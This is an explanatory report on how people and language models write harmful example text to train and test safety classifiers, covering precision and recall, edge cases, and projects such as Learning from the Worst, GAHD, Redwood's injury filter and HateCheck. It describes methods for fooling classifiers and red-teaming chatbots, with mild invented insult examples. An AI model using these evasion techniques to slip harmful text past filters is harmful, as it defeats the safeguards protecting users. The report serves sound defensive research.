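# Hand-written harmful text for training safety classifiers: what it covers, what automated generation misses, and what it costs the writers

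## What safety classifiers learn from and why people write examples for them

A safety classifier is a model that labels text as harmful or harmless, or by category of harm, so that software can block it or a person can review it. Social media companies use these classifiers to check posts and comments, and companies that offer chatbots use them to check both what users type and the replies a language model generates. The classifiers learn from examples. People write some of these specifically for training, and language models now generate a growing share. It is an open question whether human writers still supply cases and phrasings that the models miss, and whether the gain justifies the wages and the strain on the writers.

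### Input, output and training

Qwen3Guard, a typical recent family of classifiers from the Chinese company Alibaba, takes in a user's message or a chatbot's reply and returns one of three verdicts (safe, controversial or unsafe) together with a category such as violence or self-harm. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) defines "controversial" text as text whose harmfulness depends on context or on whose rules apply. The classifier that the company Astroware AI describes in *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) checks only the user's message, before the chatbot receives it. The application can then block the message, log it or pass it to a human reviewer.

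To train a classifier, developers collect a large set of labeled texts. The model reads each text and outputs the probability that it belongs to each category. (Some newer classifiers write the label as a word, and developers use the probability of that word in the same way.) The training procedure compares the output with the label, adjusts the model's weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over the whole set, usually several times. Developers also choose a threshold, such as 0.5, above which the classifier flags a text. A lower threshold catches more harmful texts but also causes more false alarms.

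The labels don't include reasons, so the model relies on whatever separates the harmful examples from the harmless ones in its training set, which may be a single word. *Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020), a project that paid people to write and label hateful text, cites earlier research showing that many models treat slurs as hateful however people use them, and that some react to the word "gay" because it appeared so often in the toxic part of the training data.

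### Precision, recall and F1

A classifier can flag a harmless text, which is a false positive (FP), or let a harmful one through, which is a false negative (FN). A harmful text that it correctly flags is a true positive (TP). *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026) gives the standard formulas:

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

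Precision is the share of flagged texts that are harmful. Recall is the share of harmful texts that the classifier flags. F1 combines the two and is closer to the lower one, so a precision of 90% and a recall of 50% give an F1 of 64%, rather than their average of 70%.

These numbers mean little unless the reader knows the make-up of the test set. Vidgen and Derczynski (2020), in *Directions in abusive language training data, a systematic review*, give the example of a test set that is 70% hate speech. A program that flags everything in it reaches 70% precision and 100% recall, for an F1 of 82%. Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, ran into this problem while building a Polish classifier. In the benchmark (a shared test set) they used, 97% of the texts are labelled "crime". Giving every text that one label scores 0.910 in micro F1, which pools all categories before computing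 the score. They recommend macro F1 instead, the plain average of the categories' separate scores.

Test sets with a high proportion of hateful posts also overstate a classifier's precision, the share of flagged posts that are actually hateful. Suppose a classifier catches 95% of hateful posts and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. If half the test posts are hateful, its precision is 95%. If only 70 posts in 10,000 are hateful, it catches about 66 of them and raises about 500 false alarms, so its precision drops to 12%. That lower rate matches the one in *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024), for which people labeled 240,000 tweets drawn at random from a single day and found that 0.7% were hateful on average. Publicly available detectors had an average precision, a summary across all thresholds, of 9.4% on those tweets, compared with 40% on the usual research datasets.

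### Edge cases and gaps in coverage

An edge case is a text that is near the line between harmful and harmless, or takes a rare form, and that a classifier is likely to get wrong. One example is "People from Millbrook are so bright, they only needed three tries to find the door", which is an insult phrased as praise and contains no rude words. Researchers often call this implicit toxicity. *Guardians and Offenders* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses a definition in which implicit toxicity works through devices such as sarcasm, euphemism and metaphor, and through knowledge that the writer and reader share.

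Coverage is how much of the range of harmful topics, targets and phrasings a dataset contains. A large dataset can still have gaps in coverage, for example if it has 5,000 insults about people's intelligence but none about their accents.

Harmless texts matter as much as harmful ones in the training data. A hard negative is a harmless text that looks harmful, such as "He called me a brainless turnip in front of the whole class and I don't know who to tell." If the classifier's only examples of "brainless turnip" are insults, it will probably flag the victim's message. A contrast pair is two nearly identical texts with opposite labels, such as "Left-handed people are ruining this town" and "Potholes are ruining this town". Only the target differs, so it must account for the difference in label. Common edits in the project that Vidgen and colleagues ran included changing the target, negating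 the attack and quoting it.

Average scores reveal gaps in coverage poorly. Suppose a test set has 1,000 harmful texts, 20 of which are backhanded compliments like the Millbrook one. A classifier that misses all 20 and catches the other 980 has a recall of 98%. If it also raises 50 false alarms, its F1 is 96.6%. If it had caught every backhanded compliment, its F1 would be 97.6%, and a one-point difference is easy to put down to noise. In general, if a form makes up a share *s* of the harmful test items, a classifier that misses every text of that form can still reach a recall of 1 − *s*. If the test set has no texts of that form, the scores won't reflect the gap at all.

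In use, a classifier that misses every backhanded compliment may miss much more than 2% of harmful text. People who find that these compliments get through have a reason to write more of them, and if the form grew to 30% of harmful traffic, recall could not exceed 70%. Macro F1 does little to reveal the gap, because it averages over categories of harm, and the same phrasing can appear in any category. Evaluators will see the gap only if they think of the form and score it separately.

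### Four sources of harmful text

Most harmful text in hate speech research was written by people for their own purposes, and researchers later collected and labelled it. The survey *Web(er) of Hate* (2025) counts 70 datasets with text from X (formerly Twitter) and 15 with text from Facebook.

A hand-written example is a text that a person writes on request for a dataset, with its intended label known from the start. Vidgen and Derczynski found only four datasets of this kind among the 63 they reviewed. For one, children played assigned roles in a classroom cyberbullying scenario; for the other three, specialists in countering hate speech wrote hateful posts themselves. Hand-writing is much more common in datasets for the safety of language models. In *SafetyPrompts*, Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues (2024) classed 70 of 144 such datasets as hand-written. But most of those writers were the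 researchers publishing the dataset, and most of the 144 datasets are for testing language models, not training classifiers.

People also edit existing text by hand, often to flip its label and make a contrast pair. Language models can generate examples from a written policy or a handful of samples. Of the 102 datasets in Röttger and colleagues' review that appeared from 2023 on, 21 consist entirely of machine-generated text.

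Some examples are only partly hand-written. In one round of *Learning from the Worst*, the writers looked up real hateful posts and had to change each one substantially before submitting it. Other teams write sentence templates by hand and use a program to fill in the blanks.

Inconsistent terms make this harder to follow. Vidgen and Derczynski call the four hand-written datasets "synthetic", a word that most recent papers reserve for the output of language models. "Human data" is more confusing, because it often means found text. *‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›* (Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko, 2025) compares machine-written toxic sentences with "human-generated" ones from an existing dataset, ParaDetox, but never says that anyone wrote the latter to order. *ToxiGAN* (Li, Fillies and Paschke, 2026) uses "real" for toxic samples from Twitter, Gab, Reddit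 and Discord.

When text written by thousands of strangers with real grudges outperforms machine-generated text as training data, the result suggests that the machine-generated text lacks something the human text has. It is weaker evidence for commissioning writers, because insults that twenty people write to a brief may lack the same thing.

### Reasons for writing examples by hand

The oldest reason for writing examples is that harmful text is rare. Vidgen and Derczynski estimate that abuse probably makes up less than 1% of ordinary online content. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) describes a team that labelled 37,000 randomly chosen comments, found personal attacks in 0.9% of them, and then searched the comments of blocked users instead. At the average rate in *HateDay*, a random sample of 20,000 tweets would contain about 140 hateful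 ones, and three annotators read every tweet in that project. Writing examples avoids this problem, and 54% of the 41,255 entries in *Learning from the Worst* are hateful.

Because harmful text is rare, dataset builders usually look for it with keyword searches, the method used for 73 of the datasets in *Web(er) of Hate*. A search finds only the words the builders thought to look for, so it misses misspellings and would never return the Millbrook sentence, which contains no word worth searching for. Targeted collection can also produce a dataset with very few authors. Vidgen and Derczynski report research finding that, in one much-cited Twitter dataset, two users wrote 70% of the sexist tweets and a single user wrote 99% of the racist ones. A classifier can do well on such data by recognising one person's style.

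Found text also raises questions of privacy and ownership. The people who posted it rarely agreed to its use, and platforms' terms limit what researchers may share. Some widely used datasets therefore contain only labels and post IDs, and anyone who wants the text must download it again. Vidgen and Derczynski cite an estimate that one dataset lost more than 60% of its content within a year because posts were no longer available. The most blatant abuse is likely to disappear first, because platforms remove it, so the remaining posts differ from the sample the researchers labelled.

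Hand-written and machine-generated text both avoid all these problems. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025) lists coverage and privacy among its reasons for having a model expand a set of human-guided examples. Rarity and privacy are good reasons not to rely on found text, but they do little to settle whether a person or a model should write the replacement.

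A stronger reason to use human writers is that they can target a classifier's specific weaknesses. If it misses backhanded compliments, its developers can ask a writer for 200 of them, about different targets, each paired with a hard negative. Writers also know which label they intend for a text, whereas an annotator reading a stranger's tweet has to guess at irony and intent. But writers can misjudge their own texts. In the first round of *Learning from the Worst*, a second annotator checked every entry, and the team threw out 385 as entirely incorrect and kept 11,157.

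Developers can also ask a language model for specific kinds of examples. For *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), another recent classifier, they prompted a model to write a harmful text and a matching hard negative together. But *HaloGuard 1.0* warns that generated prompts often look too clean, with uniform grammar, and are explicit in a way that real users rarely are. Vidgen and Derczynski have a similar concern about text that people write to order, which they call "inherently non-authentic", though they think experts working in realistic conditions can come close to authentic text.

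Language models may also refuse to produce the requested text. Li and colleagues describe models that resist writing toxic text or give sanitised, generic versions of it, and when Górski and colleagues asked a commercial model for examples about self-harm, its content filter blocked about 90% of the requests. In *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026) describe a paradox in which better safety training leaves fewer harmful outputs for the next classifier to learn from. People will write what these models refuse to write, at some risk to their own wellbeing. But teams have also found alternatives to hiring writers. Górski's team fell back on templates, and Alibaba's Qwen team used unsafe replies from its own models that had not been through safety training. Refusal is the greatest obstacle for teams that depend on another company's model.

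## How writing projects are run and what they produced

In the best-documented writing projects, people try to write texts that a live classifier mislabels. A writer enters a text and its correct label, the classifier immediately returns its own label, and the writer revises or starts over until the two labels differ. A second person checks the writer's label. The team then adds the new texts to the training data, retrains the classifier, and has the writers repeat the process with the new version. Researchers call this dynamic adversarial data collection, though a plainer name is model-in-the-loop writing.

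In 2019, Dinan and colleagues had crowdworkers try to "break" a classifier of toxic comments, then retrained it. Vidgen and colleagues report that the retrained classifier was better at handling figurative language and insults that contain no swear words. Three later teams described their work in enough detail to follow step by step. Two worked on hate speech, one in English and one in German, and the third worked on injuries in fiction. They published between 2020 and 2024, and their classifiers had between 125 and 335 million parameters, which is tiny by 2026 standards. The particular weaknesses they found are therefore only of historical interest, but more recent teams still use the same loop of attacking a classifier and retraining it.

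### *Learning from the Worst*: English hate speech in four rounds

Vidgen and colleagues ran their project from September 2020 to January 2021 with 20 writers, ten of whom worked for twelve weeks and ten for the last four. Two specialists in online hate supervised them. Every writer had half a day of training, a test assignment and at least one individual session. The writers also had a short meeting each working day and could message the specialists while writing. Of the 20, 65% were under 30, 70% had a postgraduate degree, and more than half had been targets of online abuse.

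The brief defined hate as abuse aimed at a group characteristic such as ethnic origin, religion or gender, and listed 29 identities to write about. It did not count attacks on some groups, including men and white people, as hate. The classifier was a version of RoBERTa, a small language model that developers can adapt to labelling tasks. Its initial training data came from 11 public datasets with almost 469,000 entries.

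In the first round, the writers had only their own ideas and live feedback from the classifier. The classifier got 54.7% of their entries wrong, even though many of the writers were still learning the job.

For round two, the team gave writers a list of 22 forms that earlier research had found difficult to classify, ten hateful and twelve harmless. The hateful forms included hostility expressed in cheerful words and rhetorical questions (a mild example would be "Don't left-handers just love smudging everything?"). The harmless ones included rebuttals of hate and complaints about objects, such as "This left-handed tin opener is useless." The team also introduced contrast pairs, which made up half of each round from then on. Writers had to keep the edited text realistic and vary the kind of edit, and they wrote these pairs without seeing the classifier's response.

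In round two, some writers found a sentence that worked and resubmitted it many times, changing only the group, partly to cover more groups and partly to raise their success rate. The team banned such templates because the classifier quickly learns to handle them. Other writers strained to fit an assigned form and produced sentences nobody would say.

The third problem, which bears more directly on coverage, was that the classifier had partly learned the habits of ten individual writers. It did well on entries by people whose other work was in the training data, but its performance dropped substantially when the team held back everything by certain writers and tested on that. From then on, the team drew about half of every test set from writers absent from the training data.

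In round three, the writers reworked real hateful posts and produced 9,950 entries. In round four, each writer also focused on one target group, reading forums hostile to it and looking for harmless discussions of the group that a classifier might flag.

| Round | Entries | What the writers worked from | Wrong verdicts, all entries | Hateful entries missed | Harmless entries flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
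| 1 | 11,157 | Their own ideas | 54.7% | 49.2% | 64.6% |
| 2 | 9,996 | A list of difficult forms; contrast pairs | 34.3% | 29.7% | 38.9% |
| 3 | 9,950 | Real hateful posts; contrast pairs | 27.8% | 35.1% | 20.5% |
| 4 | 10,152 | Real posts about one assigned group; contrast pairs | 27.7% | 31.7% | 23.7% |

(In its running text the paper attaches the 64.6% to hateful entries, but only the assignment in its table fits the number of entries of each kind.)

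The fall in the first column of percentages is hard to interpret. The classifier improved from round to round, which lowered the figure, but the writers improved too, which raised it. From round two onwards, half the entries were edits that people made without feedback, and these were less likely to fool the classifier, so the drop from 54.7% to 34.3% probably overstates how much the first retraining achieved.

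Among hateful entries, the share the classifier missed rose in round three, when the writers turned to real posts. This was largely because of what the team called animosity, meaning implicit or subtle abuse. The classifier missed 40.1% of animosity entries in round two and 53.8% in round three, and their share of hateful entries grew from 15% to 24%. Threats were much easier to detect, and the classifier missed only about 18% of them across the rounds. Real posts seem to have led the writers to subtler material than they had come up with on their own.

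Subtler material was also harder for people to label. In round two, three to five other writers checked each original entry that had fooled the classifier, one checked each edit, and the specialists settled disputes. Agreement on the original entries, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is what chance would give), fell from 0.82 in round two to 0.55 in round three and 0.52 in round four. Some of the classifier's errors in the later rounds were therefore on entries whose labels people also disagreed about.

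### What retraining on those entries changed

After each round, the team trained a new classifier on everything collected so far and scored it on the test sets from all four rounds. On the round-four test set, macro F1 rose from 60.9 for the initial classifier to 76.0 for the last one, and nearly all of that gain came from adding round two. Adding the 11,157 free-form entries from round one had doubled the score on round one's own test set, from 45 to 90, but left the round-four score at 60.9. Adding round two raised the round-four score to 74.8. A classifier trained only on round two, without any public datasets, reached 74.9.

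Training on entries written without guidance mostly helped the classifier recognise other entries of that sort. Training on guided entries also helped it recognise material that writers produced months later from different sources. The list of difficult forms and the contrast pairs were introduced in the same round, so the scores don't show how much each contributed.

The team tested its classifiers on HateCheck, an outside set of 3,728 short texts grouped into 29 functional tests. Each test checks one ability, such as handling negation. Accuracy rose from 60% for the initial classifier to 95% for the last. HateCheck's creators had tested four other systems, and the best of them, Google's Perspective, reached 77%.

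The classifier improved unevenly between those two figures. Hateful entries made up 65% of round one, and the classifier trained on that round labelled 91% of HateCheck's hateful texts correctly but only 67% of its harmless ones, a lower share than the previous classifier. Later rounds had equal numbers of hateful and harmless entries, and the last classifier labelled more than 90% of both kinds correctly.

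HateCheck is a less independent test than it looks. Vidgen and his teammate Zeerak Waseem had also worked on HateCheck, and the list of difficult forms in round two targets many of the weaknesses it tests. Vidgen and colleagues acknowledge the overlap. After ignoring capitals and punctuation, they found only 21 entries that matched a HateCheck text, but similarity in form matters more here than identical wording. They also point out that a suite like this can show that a classifier lacks certain weaknesses, but not that it is strong in general. Neither HateCheck nor the four test sets contain a random sample of ordinary posts, so the 95% gives little idea of how the classifier would have done on a live platform.

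### GAHD: help for writers who run out of ideas

Model-in-the-loop writing is slow, and each writer has a limited number of ideas. To address these limits, Goldzycher, Röttger and Schneider (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators*, gave their writers a different kind of help in each round. They produced GAHD, a German dataset of 10,996 examples, 42.4% of them hateful.

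The team recruited seven students and university staff for 30 hours each and added two more people for the last round. All had some knowledge of computational linguistics. In a training session, the team asked them to cover the groups, stereotypes and controversies of Germany, Austria and Switzerland, and to avoid texts that fall in the grey area of the definition. The team wanted texts that are clear to people but hard for the classifier, so the dataset leaves out edge cases where the policy is uncertain.

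Each writer entered a text and a label into a web page and saw whether the classifier, trained on existing German datasets, gave the same label. A second writer checked every text, and the researchers settled disagreements.

In round one, the writers worked without aids. They produced 2,175 distinct texts and fooled the classifier with 41.3% of their entries. The checkers disagreed with 208 labels, and many of those disputes exposed gaps in the guidelines. The team decided, for example, that an insult aimed at American or French immigrants did not count as an attack on a protected group, because those groups had no history of marginalisation in German-speaking countries. For texts that quote hate without showing what the author thinks of it, the team asked for a hint of the author's attitude in future. A company that writes its own content policy could learn as much from disputes like these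 as from the training data.

In round two, the team machine-translated the English entries of *Learning from the Worst* into German and ran the classifier on the translations. When the classifier's prediction differed from the original label, a writer checked whether the translation worked in a German context. This yielded 3,996 examples, three-quarters of them hateful. Writers could also use the translations as inspiration, and they added 138 texts of their own, 34.5% of which the classifier mislabeled.

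In round three, the team looked for hard negatives, which are non-hateful sentences that the classifier wrongly flags as hateful. They ran the classifier on a million sentences from German newspapers, assuming that the press prints very little hate speech, and it flagged 8,056. Writers reviewed the flagged sentences, starting with those the classifier was most confident about, and confirmed 3,227 examples, of which only 48 were hateful.

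In round four, each writer received about 300 earlier texts that the classifier had misclassified or classified with low confidence, to turn into contrast pairs. The classifier misclassified 37.8% of the 1,253 edited texts and 31.3% of another 160 that writers composed from scratch. The rate for texts written from scratch had been 34.5% in round two, but both batches were so small that the difference could easily be due to chance.

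The German team wrote or edited only about 3,700 of the 10,996 examples. The rest are translations and newspaper sentences that the team checked. Checking is faster than writing, and the aids worked largely by shifting people from writing to checking.

Training on all of GAHD raised the classifier's macro F1 from 62.3 to 82.2 on the GAHD test set, and by a similar amount on a German version of HateCheck. Its score dropped slightly on ordinary posts and comments from the web.

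Goldzycher and colleagues also compared the rounds by adding 800 examples from each, one round at a time, to the original training data. They concluded that the rounds of manual writing (one and four) helped more than the translations and the newspaper sentences, and that a mixture of 800 examples drawn from all four rounds helped by far the most. Accuracy on German HateCheck rose by 2.8 points with round one, 1.2 with the translations, 1.3 with round four and 9.8 with the mixture, and fell by 2.1 points with the newspaper sentences.

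That experiment doesn't clearly show whether fresh writing is better than material from elsewhere, because the samples were the same size but had very different proportions of hate, from 74% in round two to 1.5% in round three. Training on a mostly hateful sample makes a classifier more likely to flag text, and training on a mostly harmless one makes it less likely. The detailed results fit that pattern. The original classifier got only 36% of neutral statements about protected groups right. Round one raised that by 46 points, and the translations lowered it by 31. On implicit insults, the translations raised accuracy by 23 points, and round four lowered it by 30. At least part of the mixture's advantage may come from its balance of labels.

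The translated examples were also hand-written, by the English team four years earlier, so the experiment compares new hand-written text with reused hand-written text and found text. It does not test machine-generated text.

GAHD offers some evidence that the gaps were not limited to one small classifier. On its test set, Perspective had a macro F1 of 61.0 and OpenAI's moderation service 69.5. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest language model, reached 83.3 when the prompt included five examples. Every language model the team tried misclassified the same thirty texts, with or without examples in the prompt. All thirty were harmless, and many were rebuttals of hate or reports of hate crimes.

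### Redwood Research's injury filter

Unlike the earlier projects, the third tested whether model-in-the-loop writing could make a classifier almost perfectly reliable. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, ran it, and Ziegler, Nix and colleagues describe it in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022). A language model continued fan fiction one sentence at a time, and a classifier had to block any continuation in which someone got hurt. Injury stood in for a catastrophic act by a future AI system, with the advantage that people can recognise it without special training.

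The writers were contractors, mainly from the freelance site Upwork and the data company Surge AI. According to Surge AI, the people who did best had a background in creative writing, some understanding of machine learning and a lot of patience. The final sentence counted as injurious only if it introduced a new injury to a living person or animal, or revealed that a known one was worse than it had seemed, and the harm was at least as bad as a bruise or a cut. Illness and death counted as injuries. "Tom tripped over the rake and cut his knee" meets this definition. "By Monday his plaster cast was covered in signatures" also meets it, though less obviously, if nothing earlier mentioned a broken bone.

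Contractors wrote a passage on a web page and saw the classifier's estimate of the probability that it described an injury. They could submit the passage once the estimate fell below 5%, provided they still believed it described one. Other contractors then labelled the passages. Ziegler said in an interview, *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (Filan, 2022), that a running score, rather than a yes or no, let writers sense whether they were getting closer.

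The first round produced 1,492 training passages. Only 46% were labelled "injurious", so the labellers seem to have disagreed with the writers about many passages. The set-up makes this predictable, because the easiest way to lower the score is to make the injury vaguer, and eventually the passage no longer contains one.

For the second round, the team had GPT-3, a language model, paraphrase the passages people had written, and kept the paraphrases that got past the classifier. People labelled these too, because a paraphrase could leave out the injury. Of the resulting 12,514 passages, 21% were injurious. This would count as a hybrid method in *From Seed to Harvest* (2025), a project on image generators, because it combines human effort with automation.

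In the third round, contractors rewrote existing passages using a tool that highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's score and suggested replacements. The round produced 4,904 passages, 62% of them injurious. Contractors said the work was much more frustrating without the tool.

To measure progress, the team timed how long contractors took to find one failure. In the main test, which used the tool, each contractor worked against a randomly chosen classifier each day without knowing which one it was, and other contractors confirmed that the successful passages described injuries. A smaller experiment compared work with and without the tool. A failure in the original classifier took an average of 20 minutes to find without the tool and 13 with it. After three rounds of retraining, the averages were 44 minutes without the tool (95% confidence interval 31 to 67) and 26 with it.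 The team removed an ordinary passage from the training data for each new one it added, so every classifier trained on the same number of passages and the improvement came from the content of the new ones.

Accuracy on ordinary text barely changed. In a test on 100,033 fresh passages, the original and final classifiers each missed two of the 2,447 injurious ones. The original blocked 25.5% of the harmless passages and the final one blocked 24.5%. Both used an extremely cautious threshold, flagging anything with an estimated probability of injury above roughly 0.2%. The original missed so few injuries that even this large test could hardly have detected an improvement. The test does show that the new material did not noticeably make the classifier worse. Ziegler told Filan that the results were "a little bit disappointing" because the team had hoped for far greater reliability and suspected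 that other kinds of attack would still work.

The appendix to *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* reports that most of the failures contractors found involved indirect injuries, like the plaster cast. A researcher on the team, using the same tool, took about an hour to find a passage that the classifier let through even though a character unmistakably dies in it. The researchers searched differently from the contractors and found a different kind of failure. A project can therefore pay for thousands of examples and still cover only the kinds of failure its writers tend to look for.

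The team also tried to replace the writers with a language model trained to produce passages that the classifier would get wrong. They had no automatic way to check whether a passage contained an injury, so they rewarded the model whenever two slightly different classifiers disagreed about a passage. The classifiers often disagreed because one had wrongly flagged something harmless, and the model's passages lacked variety. The team collected no rigorous data on this and thought future attempts might do better. This is the only trial of a machine writer in the three projects, and it is weak evidence about the far stronger models of 2026.

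### What a fooled classifier can and cannot prove

People found gaps in all three classifiers, and they found them quickly for hate speech. In the first rounds, about half of the English entries and two-fifths of the German ones were misclassified. After retraining, the same kind of writing caused errors less often.

The design can't show whether a machine would have missed those gaps. A high success rate shows that the classifier is weak, and a language model may fool a weak classifier just as easily. To learn whether people contribute something a language model doesn't, a team would have to give both the same classifier, the same brief and the same number of attempts, have independent judges label everything, and then look for forms that only one of them found. None of the three did this, though in 2020 there was no obvious automated method to include.

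It is also unclear how much the gaps mattered in practice, because a text that fools a classifier may take a form that hardly anyone uses. GAHD slightly worsened results on ordinary web text, Redwood's filter performed as before on ordinary stories, and the English team ran no comparable test. The large gains all appear on texts that people wrote to be difficult. Those gains still have value, since people who want to get abuse past a filter also write difficult texts on purpose. But a platform whose main problem is crude abuse in large volumes shouldn't expect a twenty-point improvement.

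### Comparable projects in 2025 and 2026

Language models have since taken over much of this work. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026), a language model writes conversations to make a probe fail. A probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity instead of its text. In one version, the writing model gets a description of the probe but no scores, and each conversation in a batch must test a different hypothesis about where the probe will fail. Another model labels each conversation on its merits. After every round, it condenses the successful and unsuccessful attempts into a list of insights, and after each retraining it notes which failures the probe now handles and which areas remain unexplored.

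This is close to the routine of 2020, with a running summary in place of the daily meetings and revised guidelines. The instruction to vary the hypotheses addresses the same problem as the ban on templates. The judge automatically checks whether a text belongs to its class, which Redwood had no way of doing in 2022. However, a writer and a judge built on similar models may miss the same kinds of harm. If neither classifies a local insult as an insult, it will never enter the data. Contrast pairs are now machine-generated too, and *HaloGuard 1.0* builds its hard negatives by generating a harmless counterpart for every subcategory of harm.

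People still write harmful text by hand where models are weak in a language or lack first-hand knowledge. For *AlbanianLLMSafety* (2026), a dataset for testing chatbots, annotators wrote prompts directly in Albanian, with a target of about 200 in each of 11 categories. They wrote as a vulnerable or malicious user might, and aimed for plausible requests without trying to fool a classifier. Each prompt had to clearly fit one category. As with GAHD, that rule produces clean labels and excludes cases on the border between categories.

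The participants in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) wrote about prejudice they had faced over "jibangdae", the South Korean term for universities outside the capital region. They had 45 minutes to get a language model to produce biased statements. Most failed at first but improved quickly after their first success, and 70% said the session was too short. The task also distressed many of them. They thought examples about their own group would have been more useful than generic templates. If this learning curve is typical, a short commission produces mainly clumsy early attempts, and twelve weeks, the time half the English team worked, looks like a better length.

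The harms a dataset covers depend largely on which ones the organisers think to request, whether people or machines write the texts. One practitioner interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) had fixed 22 categories before starting. Another said most of their data concerned illegal suggestions, because these seemed "most important and most straightforward". Practitioners who reused existing datasets tended to inherit the categories in them. Writers who can choose their own subjects may cover harms outside such a list, as Redwood's researcher did, but a project loses most of that benefit if it assigns every text to a category in advance.

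*SITO* (2026) tests a commercial text-safety service in English, Ukrainian and Surzhyk, a mixture of Ukrainian and Russian. A language model generated the messages to detailed specifications, which fixed the speaker's role, the channel, a persona and how openly the message expressed the harm. For the contrast pairs, the model removed every harmful element from a message, such as a request for money or a plea for secrecy. The researchers planned to add a human-written subset as a control, to compare human and machine writing, but they ran out of time and used another machine-generated control instead.

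## Edge cases and phrasings found with hand-built tests

Writers who try to fool a live classifier find whatever it misses. In functional testing, researchers instead list the difficult forms in advance, write short texts for each one, and score a classifier on each form separately.

### How researchers built HateCheck

For *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) first listed 59 abilities that a hate speech classifier should have, which they took from earlier studies of classifiers' errors and from interviews with 21 employees of 16 British, German and American organisations. Most of these organisations monitor and report online hate. Several interviewees complained that moderation systems removed posts in which people quoted abuse to condemn it, and the team wrote two tests for that problem.

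The team cut the list to 29 abilities, 18 concerning hateful text and 11 concerning harmless text. They kept only abilities that they could test with a short English text and no surrounding conversation, and for which the interviewees and earlier research broadly agreed on the label. They left out humour because people disagree about when a joke is hateful.

For most tests, the team wrote sentence templates with a gap for the name of a group and filled it with each of seven groups, such as women, Muslims and disabled people. The 460 templates produced 3,495 texts, and the team wrote another 406 individually. Every harmless text is a small edit of a hateful one. Five trained annotators then labelled each text. If fewer than four agreed with the intended label, the team dropped the text and everything else from the same template. That left 3,728 texts of about nine words each, 2,563 hateful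 and 1,165 harmless.

The templates also show whether a classifier treats groups differently, because 421 sentences appear for all seven groups with only the group's name changed. One classifier the team tested got 35% of these right when they were about women and 69% to 74% right for every other group. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) uses the same sentences to audit four recent language models, including DeepSeek Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash.

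### Ten kinds of edge case

HateCheck covers implied insults, negation, quotation, reclaimed slurs and misspelling. Other researchers have since written tests for most of the remaining kinds in this table. The examples are invented.

| Kind | Example | Why it misleads a classifier | Usual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implied insult | "I'd sooner share a lift with a wasp than with anyone from Millbrook." | No single word is rude | Missed |
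| Negation | "No left-hander deserves to be laughed at." | The group and the hostile words are both there, and one small word reverses the meaning | False alarm |
| Quoted abuse or a reply to it | "Calling left-handers 'clumsy oafs' is unkind." | The insult appears word for word | False alarm |
| Reclaimed slur | "Our q*eer choir needs two more tenors." | The same word is an insult in other mouths | False alarm |
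| Sarcasm | "Oh good, a left-hander with scissors. We're all safe now." | The wording is positive | Missed |
| Coded term | "The spoons have found our café", on a forum where "spoons" means people from Millbrook | The word is harmless everywhere else | Missed |
| Deliberate misspelling | "Millbrook people are stoopid." | The training data may not contain that spelling | Missed |
| Emoji in place of a word | "Everyone from Millbrook is a 🤡" | A symbol carries the insult | Missed |
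| Dialect or mixed languages | "Left-handers all blur like sotong", Singapore English for "clueless" (*sotong* is Malay for squid) | The idiom is rare in most training data | Either |
| Harmless request with alarming words | "How should I shoot my sister's wedding?" | "Shoot" is common in violent text | False alarm |

### What the classifiers of 2020 got wrong

Röttger's team tested four systems in December 2020 and January 2021. Two were versions of BERT, a small language model, that the team had trained on different collections of labelled tweets. The collections are named after their lead creators, Davidson and Founta. The other two systems were commercial products, Google's Perspective and Two Hat's SiftNinja. The table gives the percentage of texts each system labelled correctly in eight of the 29 tests, where guessing would score 50%.

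| Test | BERT (Davidson) | BERT (Founta) | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implied insult | 71.4 | 61.4 | 85.0 | 0.0 |
| Hateful slur | 60.4 | 41.0 | 66.0 | 50.0 |
| Reclaimed slur | 39.5 | 33.3 | 28.4 | 18.5 |
| Negated hate | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 |
| Reply that quotes hate | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |
| Digits in place of letters | 48.0 | 43.9 | 68.2 | 16.2 |
| Neutral mention of a group | 20.6 | 58.7 | 84.1 | 100.0 |
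| Harmless swearing | 99.0 | 100.0 | 98.0 | 100.0 |

SiftNinja's high scores on harmless text mean little, because it flagged only 9% of the hateful texts. Perspective caught 89.5% of hateful texts but passed only 48.2% of harmless ones, and it flagged nearly every sentence that said a group did not deserve harm.

All four systems classified harmless swearing almost perfectly, so they were not just reacting to rude words. Harmless swearing is common in tweets, and one of the two BERT training sets has a category for posts that are offensive but not hateful. Denials of hate and reclaimed slurs are presumably much rarer in such data.

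Röttger and colleagues point out that a failed test is only indirect evidence of what caused the failure, which may be the training data or the model's design. Their results suggest that the data matters a great deal. The two BERT classifiers had the same design and nearly identical macro F1 on ordinary test data (70.8 and 70.3), but their accuracy on neutral mentions of a group differed by 38 points. *Learning from the Worst* also supports this, since its gains on HateCheck came from adding training data.

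### Which failures have lasted

Google has since deprecated Perspective, and newer systems have different weaknesses. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) reports HateCheck errors for three general language models, Llama 3, Mistral and Flan-T5, which received a definition of hate speech in the prompt and no special training. Llama 3 misclassified 6% of the texts that had digits in place of letters, compared with 32% for Perspective in 2020. On negated hate, its error rate was 37%, compared with Perspective's 96%.

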